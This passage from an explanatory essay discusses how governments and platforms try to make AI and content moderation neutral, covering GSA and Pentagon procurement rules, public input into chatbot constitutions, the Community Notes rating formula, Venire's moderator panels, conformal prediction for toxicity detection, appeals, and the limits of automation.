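Vendors objected when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause along these lines. One trade coalition argued that contractors who merely operate someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. The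 clause takes effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

In a memo dated the next day, by contrast, the Pentagon told buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and supplied standard contract language for enforcing the principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

Supporters of the order can point to real failures, such as its example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. Those changes were historically inaccurate, whatever one's politics. The order also leaves companies free to sell what they like to everyone else. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt can produce answers that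 more users trust, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. This fits the earlier surveys in which models' opinions were closest to those of left-leaning, educated people.

Critics reply that the order replaces one slant with another. Brookings asks what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice. The order's definition of DEI includes incorporating concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism, and it names no dogma from the other side. Suppose a federal health official asks a chatbot why hospital software offered extra care to so few Black patients. An accurate answer would be that the software chose patients by predicted cost, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones. Readers will disagree about whether that answer is truth-seeking or an example of the systemic racism concept that the order counts as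 DEI.

Users' perceptions cannot settle whether a model is neutral, because people judge slant by their own views. If most users found a true answer biased, softening it would raise trust and lower accuracy. Some violations are clear, as with the image generator, but neither the order nor the guidance defines neutrality for disputed cases in terms both camps would accept. The GSA's clause avoids this argument by letting officials decide what to test for, which gives vendors less to dispute than a written standard would.

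### Asking a sample of the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution for a chatbot. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals, casting more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. The finished text shared about half its concepts and values with Anthropic's own constitution. It put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

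Anthropic then trained one model on each text. The two models were about equally capable and had similar political leanings, but the one trained on the public's text showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The company later took a principle on disability rights from the experiment and added it to Claude's constitution.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank chatbot answers to contested requests and explain their rankings. It then compared these rankings with what its Model Spec would favour. It made some changes to the Spec, mostly clarifications. It declined to allow political content tailored to particular people or groups, because of the risk of targeted persuasion, and it put off allowing erotica for adults.

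Both companies kept the final say, so the participants' role was advisory. The American experiment also left out statements that divided its participants, such as those on whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. That is a sensible way to find common ground, but it gives a model no guidance on the questions that made people want a public process.

### Requiring agreement across camps

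Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to attach corrections to posts, builds the search for common ground into a formula. Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers, who act as annotators, rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core of the algorithm predicts annotator *u*'s rating of note *n* as

rᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

where μ is the overall mean, iᵤ is the annotator's leniency, iₙ is the note's quality, and fᵤ · fₙ is the match between the annotator's viewpoint and the note's. Nobody tells the program who is on the left or right. It finds the viewpoints that best explain the ratings, with a penalty on large numbers that falls hardest on quality. The program therefore explains what it can by viewpoint before it credits a note with quality. Only iₙ earns display, and the basic threshold is about 0.40.

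Suppose 90 annotators belong to camp A, with viewpoint +1, and 10 to camp B, with viewpoint −1. All are equally lenient, and μ is 0.4. Leaving out the penalty, two notes come out like this:

| | Camp A's rating | Camp B's rating | Average of all 100 | Quality (iₙ) | Viewpoint (fₙ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Note 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

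For Note 1, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for camp A and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for camp B. Camp A outnumbers camp B nine to one, so a simple average would favour Note 1. Here camp A gets no advantage from its size, and only Note 2 appears.

The same formula lets each camp veto a correction. If camp B rejects a correction because it embarrasses their side, its quality cannot rise above 0.10, even if it is true. The formula also won't catch a mistake that both camps share.

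Agreement is also slow and rare. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90 per cent of 1.7 million notes had never reached the public. Notes that did appear that year took an average of 14 days, down from more than 100 in 2022, but most people who see a post see it long before then. In July 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes, which appear only if human annotators from different camps rate them as helpful. The programs can supply more notes faster, but they won't make agreement more common unless they also write notes that opponents find easier to accept.

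The method suits notes because showing no note is tolerable when the camps disagree. A forum deciding whether to remove comments has no such neutral option. If it removes a comment only when both camps want it gone, every disputed comment stays up, as one camp wanted.

### Sending disputed cases to a panel

A forum can instead let software handle the easy cases and refer the disputed ones to people. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built such a system for Reddit's moderators. They cite two studies in which moderators of large discussion communities judged the same comments, disagreeing on 13 per cent of them in one study and 23 per cent in the other. Such disagreements normally go unnoticed because one moderator decides each case.

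Venire uses a model trained on past decisions to predict how each moderator would rule on a comment. If the predictions split too evenly, or most of them contradict the moderator handling the case, Venire recommends a panel. Other moderators then vote without seeing the earlier votes.

The obvious plan is to send panels the comments that divide moderators most, but in simulations this did not improve consistency. A little algebra shows why. If a share *p* of a large team would rule one way, a single moderator gives the majority's answer with probability *p*, and a panel of three with probability

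p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

A panel raises the chance of getting the majority's answer from 55 per cent to about 57 when the team splits 55 to 45, and from 80 per cent to about 90 when it splits 80 to 20.

Koshy and colleagues did better by calling a panel when the first moderator's decision contradicted the predicted majority. In the 80-to-20 case, a panel would ideally review only the 20 per cent of decisions that went against the majority. Two further votes would both match the majority, and so correct the decision, in 0.8² = 64 per cent of those cases. About 93 per cent of all final decisions would then match the majority. This is better than sending every case to a panel, because a panel sometimes overturns a first decision that matched the majority.

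Venire came close to the consistency of full panel review by sending just over 30 per cent of comments to panels when tested on the toxicity ratings also used for jury learning. In a more realistic test, crowdworkers applied an actual rule against rudeness from the community r/ChangeMyView, and Venire needed panels for about 60 per cent of comments. For 1,000 reported comments, that means 600 to 1,200 extra votes, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 for full review, because a panel needs a third vote only if the first two differ.

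The model was not good at spotting disagreement itself. In the second test, its predictions of whether annotators would largely agree were right 62 per cent of the time, as were people's. Always predicting agreement would have been right about 61 per cent of the time, a figure calculated from the published error rates. A newer language model might do better.

Six moderators also tried Venire on real comments, though not in live use. One could not decide whether calling someone a Marxist was an insult or a description. Another wanted panels for comments he disagreed with, to guard against his own bias. Most said the predictions affected whether they called a panel, and three said the predictions did not change their own view of a comment. People are poor judges of what sways them, so a live trial would need to check whether those three were right.

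In earlier interviews, moderators had worried about the workload and the delay. One pointed out that if an answer takes three days, the post is already gone. Another, who had a job and a child, doubted that consensus was worth the effort and said it was sufficient to agree "enough" with a colleague.

### A cut-off with a guarantee

Venire's cut-offs for calling a panel are rules of thumb, but conformal prediction sets a cut-off with a guarantee. Engineers run the model on labelled comments it was not trained on and record the probability it gives each correct label. They then find the cut-off that about 90 per cent of those probabilities reach. For a new comment, the program keeps every label whose probability reaches the cut-off. If new comments resemble the old ones, the kept labels will include the correct one at least 90 per cent of the time on average.

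Suppose the cut-off is 40 per cent. A comment that the model rates 80 per cent likely to be toxic keeps only the label "toxic", so the software acts on it. A comment rated 55 per cent likely keeps both labels, since "not toxic" has 45 per cent, so it goes to a person.

Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, applied this to comments with at least 10 annotators each. They also trained the model to predict disagreement, which they define as

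d = 1 − 2|a − 0.5|

where *a* is the share of annotators who chose "toxic". A unanimous comment scores 0 and an even split scores 1. The comment that 38 of 100 annotators found offensive would score 0.76. The program calculates a range that should contain the true score 90 per cent of the time, and refers the comment if the top of the range passes a limit that moderators choose.

The model would have mislabelled roughly 40 per cent of the comments it referred to moderators because the label was uncertain, which is a useful concentration of errors. Its forecasts of disagreement were much weaker. Each forecast was a range on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranges typically covered about two-thirds of the scale, so they ruled out little. With limits that caught 85 per cent of the ambiguous comments, the main versions also referred 56 to 65 per cent of the others. If 300 of 1,000 comments were ambiguous,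 moderators would receive 255 of them along with at least 390 that were not. Training one model for both tasks, instead of a separate model for each, made little difference. Villate-Castillo and colleagues used a small model and tested it on stored comments, not on a working forum.

Under the guarantee, a prediction is correct if it matches the majority label, even when most annotators misjudged the comment and the program repeats their mistake. The 90 per cent is also an average across all comments. If a tenth of them are in African American English, coverage could be 72 per cent for those and 92 per cent for the rest. Villate-Castillo and colleagues also tried setting a separate cut-off for each label, and a forum could set one for each dialect if it could identify dialects reliably.

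Moderators disagree most about the comments that are referred to them, so if only one moderator reviews each comment, the verdict still depends on who is on duty. Referring these comments to a panel makes the verdicts more consistent, but it also accounts for much of the cost.

### Appeals

One moderator interviewed by Koshy and colleagues suggested using panels only for appeals. The first decision would take effect at once, and a panel could reverse it later. This would avoid the delay of waiting for a panel and use people's time only on decisions that someone disputes.

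Appeals miss mistakes that nobody reports. A new member whose post is removed may leave without appealing, while a determined troublemaker appeals every time. If a forum wrongly removes 40 comments and wrongly leaves up 40 abusive ones, and only authors can appeal, successful appeals might reduce the wrongful removals to 20, but all 40 abusive comments will stay up. Targets of abuse therefore need the same right to appeal as authors. The forum should also have people check a random sample of uncontested decisions.

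### When not to automate

Some decisions should stay with people even if software could predict them well. If a school district's officials can't agree on what good teaching is, the district should not let a score decide which teachers to dismiss, because nobody could show that a given dismissal was a mistake. A court that takes a child from her parents owes them a hearing before someone who can listen to an unexpected explanation, change their mind and answer for the result. Even an accurate prediction of what most judges would order does not give the parents that hearing.

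Defenders of automation reply that people also apply someone's standard, and often apply it worse. The selection panel at St George's was prejudiced before anyone wrote a program, and the program made the prejudice easier to expose. Human moderators often disagree with each other without knowing it.

The reply is right that keeping people in charge does not make a decision neutral. The parents still have a claim to a hearing, but that claim is worth little if the judge has four minutes per case or always follows the software. Review by doctors, for example, did little to correct the hospital software's bias. People who review a model's output need the time and authority to depart from it, and should record their reasons when they do. A court could also check its judges by using a model to find similar cases that ended differently, without letting the model decide any cases.

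Refusing to automate also has a drawback. If a forum receives 100,000 comments a day and a moderator needs ten seconds for each, reading them all takes about 278 hours, or 35 people working eight-hour shifts. Five moderators would leave about 86,000 comments unread each day, and any abuse in them would stay up unless someone reported it.
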